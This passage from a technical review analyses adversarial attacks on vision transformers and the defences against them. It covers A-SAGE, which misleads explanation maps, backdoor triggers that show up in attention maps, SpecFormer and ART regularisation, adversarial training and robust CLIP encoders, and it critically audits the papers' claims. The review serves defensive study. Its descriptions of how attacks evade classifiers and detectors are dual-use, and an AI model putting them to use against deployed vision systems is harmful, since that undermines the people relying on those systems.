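Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, took the opposite approach. Their attack, A-SAGE, causes a misclassification and moves the explanation away from the object, with the aim of producing a map that seems to justify the wrong answer. It uses PGD-style steps to minimise

L = L_class + 0.4 · L_attn + 0.6 · L_LRP

L_class lowers the score and probability of the true class. L_attn is the negative of the average entropy of the attention weights, so minimising it spreads the attention out. Entropy is zero when a token attends to only one token, and is highest, at 7.6 bits, when it attends equally to all 197. For L_LRP, the attack first computes an LRP map of the clean image and marks the most relevant patches as key patches and the rest as background. L_LRP is the average relevance of the key patches minus that of the background, so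 lowering it moves relevance from the object to its surroundings.

The team computed the perturbations on the transformer CaiT-S and tested them on models the attack had not used. The perturbations fooled ViT-B on 79.4% of images, DeiT-B on 91.2% and the CNN ResNet-50 on 49.7%. The explanation terms contributed only part of this success. When the attack used another transformer as the source, the average success rate on eight transformers, including the source, was 76.0% with the classification loss alone and 83.0% with all three terms. The attack also allowed large changes to the image. Changing every colour value by the full 16/255 would give a PSNR of 24 dB, far below the 40 dB that payload studies use as a threshold for invisibility.

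The claim that the false maps are coherent has less support. Zheng and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the LRP maps before and after the attack, and most values were close to zero. This shows that the maps changed, but a map of random noise would also have a similarity near zero. The evidence for coherence comes from examples. In one, ViT-B classified a cup of espresso as eggnog, and its map moved from the dark liquid to the white froth, which fits the wrong label. On the same image, another model's attention spread into the background.

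The loss also does not reward a map for fitting the wrong class. The attack always computes the LRP map for the true class and only pushes relevance off the original object. It may often produce plausible false explanations as a by-product, but testing this would require showing people the maps without the labels and asking which class each map supports. The results do show that an attacker can control what the map highlights, so the map is not reliable proof of sound reasoning.

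### Detecting attacks from explanations

An attack that is not designed to account for the attention map often visibly disturbs it, which could help a defender detect the attack. Wu and colleagues report that rollout maps of clean and attacked images differ in their regions of high attention. They trained a detector on three ViTs and six attacks, and its AUC was over 0.95 for every attack.

However, the detector doesn't use the map. It is a single linear layer applied to the encoder's output features, so the result shows that attacks leave a trace in those features, which contain much more than the attention weights. The attacks were also strong. The PGD attack had a budget of 0.0625 (about 16/255) and cut the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 79.3% to 4.1%. At full budget, such a perturbation has about 2,000 times the energy of the LSB payload in the earlier example, so the AUC is weak evidence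 of how well the method would detect hidden messages.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues propose a map-based detector that works even against AdViT. It combines EfficientNet, a CNN, with a gradient-boosted classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. AdViT keeps the map close but not identical to the original, so a trained detector might find regularities that a person would miss. The attacker can respond by adding the detector's score to the loss, as in the adaptive attacks described in the first section.

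Maps have been more directly useful against backdoors with a conspicuous trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), a ViT's explanation map clearly highlighted a trigger pasted onto a test image, whereas the maps of CNNs did not. Covering the most highlighted region before classifying the image reduced the attack's success. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) used rollout on SAM2, a model that outlines objects in video. A backdoor that worked drew the model's attention to the trigger, while a standard backdoor method that failed on SAM2 left the maps almost unchanged. The paper shows this comparison for only a few example frames.

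In both cases the trigger is in one place. Wang, Wang and Jing put a faint trigger in the patches a model already attends to, which would leave much less for an attention map to highlight, and a payload spread over the whole image leaves no single region to cover. A sudden change in the map is a reason to examine an image more closely, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the image is clean.

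### Limiting what the attention matrices can amplify

Attention regularisation is meant to limit how much attention changes when the input changes, either by adding a penalty to training or by imposing a constraint. *SpecFormer* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) penalises the weights that produce the queries, keys and values.

The largest singular value of a matrix W, written σ(W), is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If σ(W) is 3, multiplying a perturbation of length 0.1 by W gives a vector of length at most 0.3. The corresponding quantity for a nonlinear function is its local Lipschitz constant, the greatest ratio of output change to input change within a small region around a given input.

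Let x_j be token j and P_ij the attention weight that token i gives to it. The output for token i is

f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j W_V

A small change in x_j affects this output in two ways. It changes the value x_j W_V, which the output includes with weight P_ij. It also changes the scores from which softmax computes the weights, and these scores depend on W_Q and W_K. The first effect is at most proportional to σ(W_V), and the second to the product of all three singular values. Adding both effects over all pairs of tokens, Hu and colleagues obtain this bound on the Lipschitz constant:

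N(N + 1) · (‖X₀‖ + δ₀)² · [σ(W_V)σ(W_Q)σ(W_K) + σ(W_V)]

Here N is the number of tokens, ‖X₀‖ is the L2 norm of all the tokens together and δ₀ is the radius of the region. If all three singular values fall from 2 to 1, the expression in square brackets falls from 10 to 2.

The bound can be used to choose which weights to penalise, but it is far too loose to certify a prediction. For ViT-B/16, N(N + 1) is 39,006. If normalisation gives the 768 entries of each token a mean square of 1, ‖X₀‖² is about 151,000. Even with all three singular values equal to 1, the bound is about 12 billion, which would allow a token change of size 0.01 to shift the attention output by more than 100 million.

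The training loss adds the squares of the singular values, summed over every head and layer:

L = L_class + λ · Σ [σ²(W_Q) + σ²(W_K) + σ²(W_V)]

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing singular values exactly at every step would be slow, so Hu and colleagues use power iteration. They multiply a vector by the matrix and its transpose in turn, which rotates the vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, starting midway between them gives an estimate of 2.86 after one round and 3.00 after two. One round per training step is enough, because the weights change little from one step to the next and the vector carries over. Training takes 1.5 times as long as usual.

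Training can reduce this penalty without making the model more stable. If it halves W_V and doubles the matrix that follows, the attention block computes the same function, but the penalty on W_V falls by three quarters. The MLP blocks, which can also amplify a perturbation, are not penalised. The smaller singular values that Hu and colleagues found in the attention layers are therefore not sufficient evidence of a more stable model.

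### What AutoAttack did to SpecFormer's gains

Hu and colleagues tested SpecFormer against FGSM and two-step PGD (PGD-2) at a budget of 2/255. They also tested the larger models against AutoAttack. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 without adversarial training.

| Model | Clean, plain | Clean, SpecFormer | PGD-2, plain | PGD-2, SpecFormer | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, SpecFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
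| ViT-B | 93.0 | 96.5 | 31.9 | 52.9 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| DeiT-S | 92.3 | 95.0 | 30.5 | 52.8 | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| ConViT-S | 93.5 | 95.6 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 22.6 | 21.0 |

The penalty appears to add about 20 points of accuracy under PGD-2. Under AutoAttack, it adds roughly one point for two of the models and lowers accuracy for the third. Most of the images that the penalty seemed to protect were still vulnerable, but PGD-2's two steps were too few to find the perturbations. Hu and colleagues don't state AutoAttack's budget in these tests, so a larger budget than PGD-2's could explain part of the drop. For most of the smaller models, accuracy under AutoAttack was zero with or without the penalty.

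SpecFormer's gains on other datasets varied. On Imagenette, it raised ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.6% to 20.0%. On the full ImageNet, it raised accuracy under PGD-2 only from 10.8% to 11.6%.

These measurements may be noisy. With the same λ, penalising only the query matrices of ViT-S gave 35.3% accuracy under PGD-2, and penalising only the key matrices gave 29.0%. Queries and keys play the same role in the bound, so the bound gives no reason to expect a difference. Either the bound omits something important, or results vary by several points between training runs.

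The penalty can also be added to adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. This improved accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 0.50 points across models and datasets at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The results for plain ViT-S on CIFAR-10 are hard to believe, because accuracy is 35.5% under 20-step PGD but 46.3% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD, so accuracy under it should be no higher if the model, images and budget were the same.

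### Bounding every sensitivity separately

A single Lipschitz constant describes the worst direction and ignores all the others. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART* (short for Attention-Regularized Transformer), use a separate bound for every pair of input and output numbers. Let X[j,g] be entry g of token j before the attention block, and Z[i,f] entry f of the output for token i. The Attention Sensitivity Tensor (AST) is a four-dimensional array A of numbers that satisfy

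|∂Z[i,f] / ∂X[j,g]| ≤ A[i,f,j,g]

for every input in a chosen range. Each entry therefore limits how fast one output number can change in response to one input number.

The mean value theorem turns these limits on slopes into a limit on the total change. For a function of one variable, it says that the average slope between two points equals the actual slope at some point between them. For many variables, the same holds along the straight line from X to the perturbed input X + δ. Some point C on that line satisfies

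Z[i,f](X + δ) − Z[i,f](X) = Σ_j Σ_g (∂Z[i,f] / ∂X[j,g])(C) · δ[j,g]

Nobody needs to know where C is. As long as the whole line is inside the chosen range, each slope at C is no larger than its entry in A. Taking absolute values gives

|Z[i,f](X + δ) − Z[i,f](X)| ≤ Σ_j Σ_g A[i,f,j,g] · |δ[j,g]|

In a two-token example of attention, each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. Token 1 is 1 and token 2 is 2. The scores for token 1 are 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 2 = 2, which softmax turns into weights of 0.269 and 0.731. Its output is therefore 0.269 × 1 + 0.731 × 2 = 1.731.

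A hidden change raises token 2 to 2.2. The weights become 0.231 and 0.769, and the output rises by 0.191 to 1.922. The slope with respect to token 2 is 0.928 at the start, of which 0.731 comes from the larger value and 0.197 from the shift in attention, and 0.982 at the end. The average slope is 0.191 / 0.2 = 0.956, which lies between the starting and ending slopes, as the theorem requires. With 0.982 as the AST entry, the bound on the increase is 0.982 × 0.2 = 0.196, slightly above the actual increase.

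Real models have too many variables to find the largest slope exactly, so Bouri and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which starts with a range for each input and computes a range for every later quantity. These ranges widen quickly. In the example, the true range of the weight on token 2 is 0.731 to 0.769, but their rule for softmax combines the smallest numerator with the largest denominator and vice versa, which gives a range of 0.629 to 0.893.

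### The ART loss

ART adds up all the entries of the AST in every attention layer to get a penalty, R_AST, and trains the model on

L = (1 − λ) · L_CE + λ · R_AST

L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For the two-token model before the change, with the input range reduced to that single point, the entries are:

| | Response to token 1 | Response to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of token 1 | 0.269 | 0.928 |
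| Output of token 2 | 0.091 | 1.196 |

The penalty terms sum to 2.48. If the cross-entropy is 0.50 and λ is 0.6, the loss is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 2.48 = 1.69, most of which comes from the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by making the attention weights less responsive or the values smaller.

The second option has the same loophole as SpecFormer. Halving the value weight halves every entry in the table and cuts the loss to 0.94, but if a later matrix doubles to compensate, the model behaves exactly as before. This affects the measurement that Bouri and colleagues use to explain ART's robustness. On CIFAR-10, the sum of the AST entries in one layer of a ViT was 833 with ordinary training and 0.04 with ART, about 20,000 times smaller. If attention had really become that insensitive, the CLS token would receive almost no information about the image. So either later weights restore much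 of the lost scale, or the sums don't measure the model's real sensitivity.

The reported training time also suggests that the code does not compute every interval. For a single head of ViT-B/16, the AST has 197 × 64 × 197 × 768, or about 1.9 billion, entries, yet Bouri and colleagues report that ART takes only 1.25 times as long as ordinary training. They mention a "gradient-based structure" in connection with the penalty, which would be much faster.

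The paper's bound from the mean value theorem is sound, but two of its further theoretical claims contain mistakes. The paper states that the largest entry of the AST is a Lipschitz constant when changes are measured by their largest entry. In the table, the largest entry of the AST is 1.196. But the output of token 2 falls as token 1 rises, so lowering token 1 and raising token 2 by the same tiny amount t changes that output by (0.091 + 1.196)t = 1.287t. The correct constant requires a sum over the inputs.

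The other mistake is in the proof of the certified radius, within which no perturbation is supposed to change the prediction. The proof ensures that the predicted class's logit falls by less than its lead over the runner-up, but the runner-up's logit can also rise. If the lead is 4, the prediction changes when the top logit falls by 3 and the runner-up's rises by 3. Bouri and colleagues report certified results only for text, so the image results below don't depend on this proof.

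### ART on CIFAR-10

The image tests use FGSM and PGD-2, with a stated budget of 8/255. These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly:

| Model | Clean, plain | Clean, ART | FGSM, plain | FGSM, ART | PGD-2, plain | PGD-2, ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 87.09 | 85.13 | 45.56 | 51.16 | 22.35 | 48.28 |
| DeiT-Ti | 86.40 | 82.26 | 46.10 | 47.40 | 14.46 | 42.02 |
| ConViT-Ti | 87.78 | 97.06 | 48.89 | 53.79 | 20.26 | 49.57 |

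ViT-S gains 26 points of accuracy under PGD-2 and loses two on clean images, while DeiT-Ti loses about four on clean images. At face value, this trade-off is worthwhile for anyone who expects attacks. ConViT-Ti, whose attention is built to favour nearby patches, differs in that its clean accuracy rises by more than nine points. On CIFAR-100 it rises by 21, from 64.68% to 85.65%.

A penalty that restricts attention is unlikely to improve ordinary classification that much. More likely, the plain and regularised models come from different experiments. All the plain figures in the table match those in Hu and colleagues' paper to the second decimal, which would almost never happen with independent training runs, so Bouri and colleagues apparently took them from there. In that paper, plain Swin-Ti, another small transformer, reached 97.51%, so a clean accuracy of 97% doesn't require the penalty.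 ConViT-Ti may have had better pretrained weights or a different training procedure in Bouri and colleagues' experiment, which might also explain some of its gain under attack.

Hu and colleagues also obtained the borrowed figures with a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the 8/255 that Bouri and colleagues state. If the stated budget is correct, the ART models faced a larger perturbation than the plain ones, and the table understates their advantage. If the ART models were tested at 2/255, the budgets match but the training may still differ. The rise from 22.35% to 48.28% does not isolate the effect of the penalty in either case.

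Training the same model with the same code and λ set to zero would isolate the penalty's effect. Bouri and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 0.9 but did not include zero. Over that range, the weight of the penalty relative to the cross-entropy grows 81-fold, while accuracy under PGD-2 stays between 46.2% and 48.3% and clean accuracy between 83.5% and 85.3%. Perhaps even the weakest penalty achieves the full effect, but the results would be just as flat if the rest of the training procedure produced most of the gain.

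The differences between attacks don't fit the paper's explanation either. Bouri and colleagues argue that ART limits the slope at a point, so it should help most against FGSM, which relies on that slope, and have a "more moderate" effect on PGD. In the table, however, ART gains 26 to 29 points under PGD-2 but one to six under FGSM.

PGD-2 is a weak test. For example, with steps of 2/255 and no random start, it could move a colour value only halfway to a limit of 8/255. A PGD attack with 50 or 100 steps could reach that limit and follow a curved loss. AutoAttack would also guard against changes in the scale of the logits, which a penalty on weights can cause. Its Square Attack would show whether the penalty had only made the gradients less useful. SpecFormer's gain for ViT-B fell from 21 points to about one under AutoAttack. ART might hold up better, but the paper reports no AutoAttack results.

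### Methods that work on tokens

Other defences focus on which tokens the model relies on. Guo and colleagues proposed attention diversification in 2023 because many tokens in a ViT concentrate on the same few others. If noise or blur damages those few, the damage spreads to every token. Their method adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the cosine similarity between different tokens' attention weights. Two tokens that both divide their attention as (0.9, 0.1) have a similarity of 1. If the second changes to (0.1, 0.9), the similarity drops to 0.22 and the penalty shrinks.

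The diversification penalty has a different aim from ART's. A model could satisfy it while its attention still changes sharply with the input, or satisfy ART's penalty while every token attends steadily to the same place. The macaw photograph in the first section shows an example of the kind of failure that diversification addresses, because noise over a few birds was enough to cause an error.

Kang and Song (2025) observed that tokens unrelated to the object become active when an adversarially trained ViT classifies attacked images. Their method, *Rect-ViT*, uses gradients related to the class to correct these activations during the forward pass, so that the pattern of active tokens on attacked images comes closer to that on clean ones. It supplements adversarial training.

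Rect-ViT improved average accuracy under four standard attacks by 0.64 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.72 points on Imagenette. On the full test sets, that would be about 64 more correctly classified images out of 10,000 and 68 more out of 3,925. Kang and Song call the gains modest. Comparing them with the far larger gains reported for ART is misleading because Rect-ViT starts from models that adversarial training has already made more robust.

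### Payloads remain untested

There are no reported tests of these methods on steganographic payloads. SpecFormer and ART were tested on adversarial noise, Rect-ViT on four standard attacks, and attention diversification mainly on visible corruption such as noise and blur.

The penalties would probably reduce the effect of a payload somewhat, because a smaller slope limits the response to any change, even one not optimised against the model. But there is little to gain, since ViT-B/16 lost only two points of accuracy to hidden messages in the test by Shukri and colleagues. ART lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about two points for ViT-S and about four for DeiT-Ti. The models and tests differ, but an operator worried only about ordinary hidden messages could easily lose more accuracy to the defence than to the messages.

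Backdoors are harder to defend against with a sensitivity penalty. The penalty discourages the model from amplifying a faint trigger, but training on poisoned data rewards it for doing so, and the model can amplify the trigger in the MLP blocks, which neither SpecFormer nor ART penalises. Comparing regularised and unregularised ViTs trained on a dataset with steganographic triggers would show which effect is stronger.

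## Adversarial training and what it protects against

Adversarial training changes the images a model learns from instead of penalising its weights. An attack searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image, and the model learns to classify the perturbed image correctly. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most effective defence against adversarial examples. It protects against the kind of change used in training, but its protection against other kinds ranges from substantial to none.

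### One training step

The objective has a maximum inside a minimum:

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and N for the number of training images. The inner part looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer part looks for weights that keep even that loss low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. One training step runs as follows:

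1. Take a batch of images and hold the weights fixed.
2. Run PGD for K steps to find a perturbation δ for each image.
3. Compute the loss on x + δ with the true label y, and update the weights: θ ← θ − η∇_θ L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where η is the step size.
4. Discard the perturbations. The weights have changed, so the next batch needs an attack on the new model.

An example classifier has two inputs, with weights of 3 and 1, and the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score of the true class. For an image with inputs 0.5 and 0.2, s is 1.7. If the perturbation budget allows each input to change by up to 0.1, the worst perturbation lowers both by that amount, and s falls to 1.3. With a learning rate of 1, training on the perturbed image raises the weights by 0.086 and 0.021, whereas training on the original image would raise them by 0.077 and 0.031. Adversarial training therefore shifts the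 model more towards the first input than ordinary training does. If the second input had been 0.05, less than the budget, the adversarial update would have lowered its weight.

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes another pair. Three-step PGD therefore takes about four times as much compute as ordinary training, and ten-step PGD about eleven times. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times.

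Using fewer attack steps during training can make the model less robust. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained XCiT-L12, a large ViT variant, with a single attack step, and it classified 43.8% of ImageNet images correctly under attack. With two steps, accuracy under attack rose to 47.6%.

### What vision transformers need

Early attempts to train ViTs adversarially often failed. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) identified which parts of the procedure matter, using CIFAR-10 and Imagenette with a perturbation budget of 8/255. A ViT-B trained from random weights could not fit even the training data, and its accuracy on attacked training images stayed at about 30%. Starting from a model pretrained normally on ImageNet raised robust accuracy by about 20 points. Pretraining on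 the much larger ImageNet-21K gave no further gain.

Gradient clipping, which shrinks any weight update whose gradient is too large, was just as necessary. Without it, ViT-B's gradients exploded at the start of training and the model ended at 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. ViT-B reached 48.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 when gradients were clipped. CNNs hardly needed clipping. *S2O* (2026), which adds statistics of the weights to adversarial training, still starts its ViTs from ImageNet pretraining and clips their gradients.

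Mo and colleagues also proposed two ways to start with weaker attacks. Attention random dropping changes only the gradient that PGD uses. Because of the residual connection, the gradient through an attention block A has the factor

u · ∂A/∂z + 1

where u is normally 1. The method sets u to 0 at random, so the attack ignores how that block's attention would respond. Perturbation random masking instead removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. Both start at full strength and fade out over the first 5 to 20 epochs (passes through the training data), after which training continues against the full attack.

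Together, the two methods raised ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 50.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.0% to 69.6% on Imagenette. The comparison slightly favours them, because Mo and colleagues chose the best of four warm-up lengths for each model. All the Imagenette accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 images and a gain of 13 images. ConViT-S improved far more, from 30.6% to 48.9% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training had nearly failed on that model, whose clean accuracy was only 54.0%, so the main benefit of a gentle start may be to prevent failed runs.

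Debenedetti and colleagues used a simpler warm-up that raises ε from zero to its full value over ten epochs. They also dropped the heavy data augmentation that ViTs normally need, such as blending two photographs or pasting part of one into another, and raised weight decay tenfold. For XCiT-S12 on ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 28.7% to 29.4% with the warm-up, to 38.8% when augmentation was also reduced, and to 41.8% when weight decay was raised as well. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, caused no further misclassifications after the gradient-based attacks, which is a good sign that the gain is real and not an effect of misleading gradients.

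The advice on augmentation seems to conflict with Mo and colleagues' finding that two of the blending methods helped. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, offer a likely explanation: heavy augmentation makes an already difficult problem harder, but training can still succeed if the model starts from good weights from ordinary training. They trained ViT-S at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and added one change at a time. The last two columns show accuracy under types of attack not used in training. L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes.

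| Training of ViT-S | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation | 61.5 | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 |
| Pretrained start | 66.8 | 39.1 | 34.5 | 12.6 |
| Heavy augmentation added | 65.2 | 39.2 | 37.3 | 16.2 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| Same, with convolutional stem | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

Heavy augmentation made almost no difference to this model's L-infinity robustness unless training also ran longer. Mo and colleagues saw no benefit from longer training, but they compared 40 with 80 epochs on much smaller datasets.

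The convolutional stem replaces the single linear patch embedding with four small convolutional layers. It helped on every measure, most of all against the two unfamiliar attacks. In ordinarily trained ViTs, by contrast, a convolutional front end increased vulnerability to fine-grained noise. Perhaps the early layers detect edges and lines in both cases, but only adversarial training makes that detection hard to disturb.

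An adversarial training run that starts well can still deteriorate. Liu, Yang and colleagues describe how robust accuracy swings from one epoch to the next early in training. Later, accuracy on the training images keeps rising while robust accuracy on test images falls. Their method averages the weights from before and after each epoch, giving the older weights more influence as training goes on. Debenedetti and colleagues handle the late decline by keeping the version of the model that scored best under FGSM.

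### Current results on ImageNet

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong models trained with three-step PGD. *VanillaBench* (2026) analyses the models on the RobustBench leaderboard. All figures below are for L-infinity attacks at 4/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
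| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 | Reznik and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 49.7 | Reznik and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8 | 62.1 | *VanillaBench* |
| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 83.9 | 71.0 | Wang and colleagues |

The first four rows use 1,000 images, so each has a margin of error of about three points. The improvement over ordinary training is far larger than that. The undefended ViT-B/16 in the first section had no accuracy left at a budget of 0.01, which is smaller than 4/255 (about 0.016). AutoAttack still changes the answer for about a third of the images that the adversarially trained ViT-B/16 classifies correctly without an attack.

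The highest figure comes from an older system, AdvXL, which Wang, Li and colleagues described in January 2024. It is well ahead of the leaderboard models in *VanillaBench*, which reach at most 64%. Its ViT-g/14 model has a billion parameters, and its training included over five billion image samples, drawn with repetition from a web collection of about 1.3 billion captioned pictures. Training took about 15 times as much computation as for the previous best model.

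AdvXL keeps compute low for a model of its size by doing most of its training on shrunken images with one-step PGD, then finishing with a short period of full-size images and three-step PGD. An image of 112 by 112 pixels has a quarter as many patches as a standard one, and one-step PGD needs two pairs of forward and backward passes per training step instead of four. Each step in the first stage therefore takes about an eighth as much compute as one in the final stage. In a test on ViT-B/16, shrinking the images lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.0 points.

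Increasing model size alone did little to improve robustness. With ImageNet as the only training data, ViT-H/14 scored 54.8% under 20-step PGD, slightly below the smaller ViT-L/16 at 55.0%. When trained for longer on the web collection, ViT-H/14 reached 68.2%. ViTs also gained more from extra data than CNNs did. On ImageNet alone, ViT-B/16 was about a point behind the comparable ConvNeXt-B, but with 400 million web images added, ViT-L/16 was almost four points ahead of ConvNeXt-L.

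### Robust versions of CLIP

Many systems use the image encoder of CLIP without retraining it, so a robust encoder could protect all of them. Most studies fine-tune the published encoder on attacked ImageNet photographs. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) credits TeCoA (2023) as the first such method. TeCoA compares each attacked image with CLIP's text vectors for the class names and trains the encoder to match the image to the correct one.

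FARE does without class names. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), its purpose was to reduce TeCoA's overfitting. Its inner search looks for the perturbation that moves the image's vector furthest from the one the original CLIP gave the clean image, and training then pulls the two together:

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ) − f_original(xᵢ)‖²

This is a direct penalty on the worst representation shift, so it should suit encoders whose later use is unknown.

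Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained a CLIP-type model on attacked images from the start. The model, ΔCLIP, learns to match web images to their captions while PGD perturbs the images to disrupt the match. The next table compares ΔCLIP with the two fine-tuned encoders. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet-R, clean | ImageNet-R, 4/255 |
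|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 76.6 | 0 | 89.1 | 0 |
| TeCoA ViT-L/14 | 74.9 | 42.5 | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 80.2 | 40.7 |
| ΔCLIP ViT-H/14, 336-pixel input | 74.8 | 60.0 | 91.3 | 81.5 |

TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it trained on, but loses its advantage on ImageNet-R. This fits the objection in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) that fine-tuning on a classification dataset departs too far from CLIP's original training, which weakens the encoder and limits how well its robustness transfers. ΔCLIP avoids this problem, but it is also larger and trained on more data, so starting adversarial training early can't account for all of its 17.5-point lead over TeCoA on ImageNet.

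The best evidence for starting adversarial training early comes from the same team's experiments on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures using a CLIP encoder. Adversarial training of LLaVA collapsed with an ordinary CLIP encoder but worked with ΔCLIP. When the team attacked the resulting model, the perturbations began to form writing in the image. An attacker who can no longer find a meaningless pattern that works may have to use text, which a person or an OCR filter is more likely to notice.

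A robust image encoder protects only against changes to the image. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested CLIP models against small edits to the text as well. Models with a FARE image encoder but an ordinary text encoder had almost no accuracy left after four or more character changes.

### Training on blur and noise

Some papers use "adversarial training" for training on damaged images that no attack has produced. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues do so in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, which fine-tunes a ViT-B/16 on blurred or noisy photographs. This is corruption training. It has no inner maximum, and the damage doesn't depend on the model:

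min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ L(f_θ(T(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

T is a fixed kind of damage, here Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, each at three strengths. The team trained six models for at most ten epochs, each on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with one kind and strength of damage, and tested them on 1,000 other photographs.

| Model, tested on blurred images | Correct class ranked first | In top five | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
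| Original | 64.9% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Tuned on blur of strength 1 | 72.5% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Tuned on blur of strength 2 | 74.4% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Tuned on blur of strength 4 | 75.3% | 92.9% | 95.4% |

The 10.4-point gain from the strongest blur is too large to be chance, though the last two models differ by only nine images. Accuracy rose most for the top answer, so training often moved a class that was already near the top into first place. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy stayed at about 5%.

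Fine-tuning helped only with the kind of damage in the training images. Training on blur made almost no difference on noisy images, and vice versa. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit, since it should have improved both groups of models on both kinds of damage. Accuracy on undamaged images barely changed.

To locate the change inside the model, Gao and colleagues applied the final classifier to the CLS token after every layer, a technique called the logit lens, which shows the class the model would predict if it stopped there. On average, the tuned models ranked the correct class first at an earlier layer than the original did, especially on blurred images. Each model's average covers only the images for which it reaches the correct class at some layer, so the images differ slightly between models. The extra images that a tuned model can recognise are probably harder,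 so if anything this would make the effect look smaller.

The team also compared how widely attention spreads over the patches, but their description of the result contradicts itself. They report that blur concentrates the original model's attention more than the tuned model's, then conclude that tuning helps the model focus on specific patches. It is therefore unclear whether tuning concentrates attention or spreads it out.

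Finally, Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-to-last layer and compared each patch's features in the clean and damaged images. The similarities had nearly the same distribution in the original and tuned models, and the researchers suggest that tuning did not fundamentally change what the model represents.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the feature comparison covers the patch tokens, while the prediction comes from the CLS token. Tuning may have left the patch features unchanged but altered how attention collects them, which would explain both the earlier correct answers and the stable similarities. Comparing the CLS token's features would test this.

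### Skin images, from 27.6% to 90.0%

Sadik and colleagues report the largest recovery. Their "adversarial watermarks" were PGD perturbations of photographs of skin conditions, and after adversarial training, all three of their models did much better on attacked images.

| Model | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.4% | 27.6% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 70.0% | 81.6% |
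| VGG16 | 84.0% | 54.4% | 82.6% |

Sadik and colleagues conclude that a fragile ViT can become highly robust, and that such models can be safe in medical use if properly protected. But they don't give the perturbation budget, step size or number of steps, so readers can't tell how strong the attack was. They also used only the PGD attack and don't report clean accuracy after adversarial training.

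The paper also doesn't make clear which model the final attack targeted. It describes adding perturbed images to the dataset, but not recomputing them as the model changes. If the test images came from an attack on the original ViT, the 90.0% measures resistance to perturbations computed for that model, and a new attack on the adversarially trained model might succeed far more often.

Two details make this likely. The ViT's accuracy under attack is only 4.4 points below its original clean accuracy, whereas the best CIFAR-10 ViT-B of Mo and colleagues scored 84.9% on clean images and 50.0% under AutoAttack, a gap of 34.9 points. Classifying skin photographs into five classes may be an easier task, and the perturbation budget may have been smaller, but the difference is still large. The ViT's training loss also fell below 0.1 in fewer than 15 epochs, which means the model typically gave the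 correct class a probability of about 90% on the attacked training images. That is unusual when the attack adapts to every change in the weights.

A model trained on a fixed set of attacked images can also learn to read the true label from the noise. PGD noise can contain information about that label, as the CLIP defence in the first section showed. This shortcut raises the model's accuracy on similar noise but does not teach it to resist a new attack.

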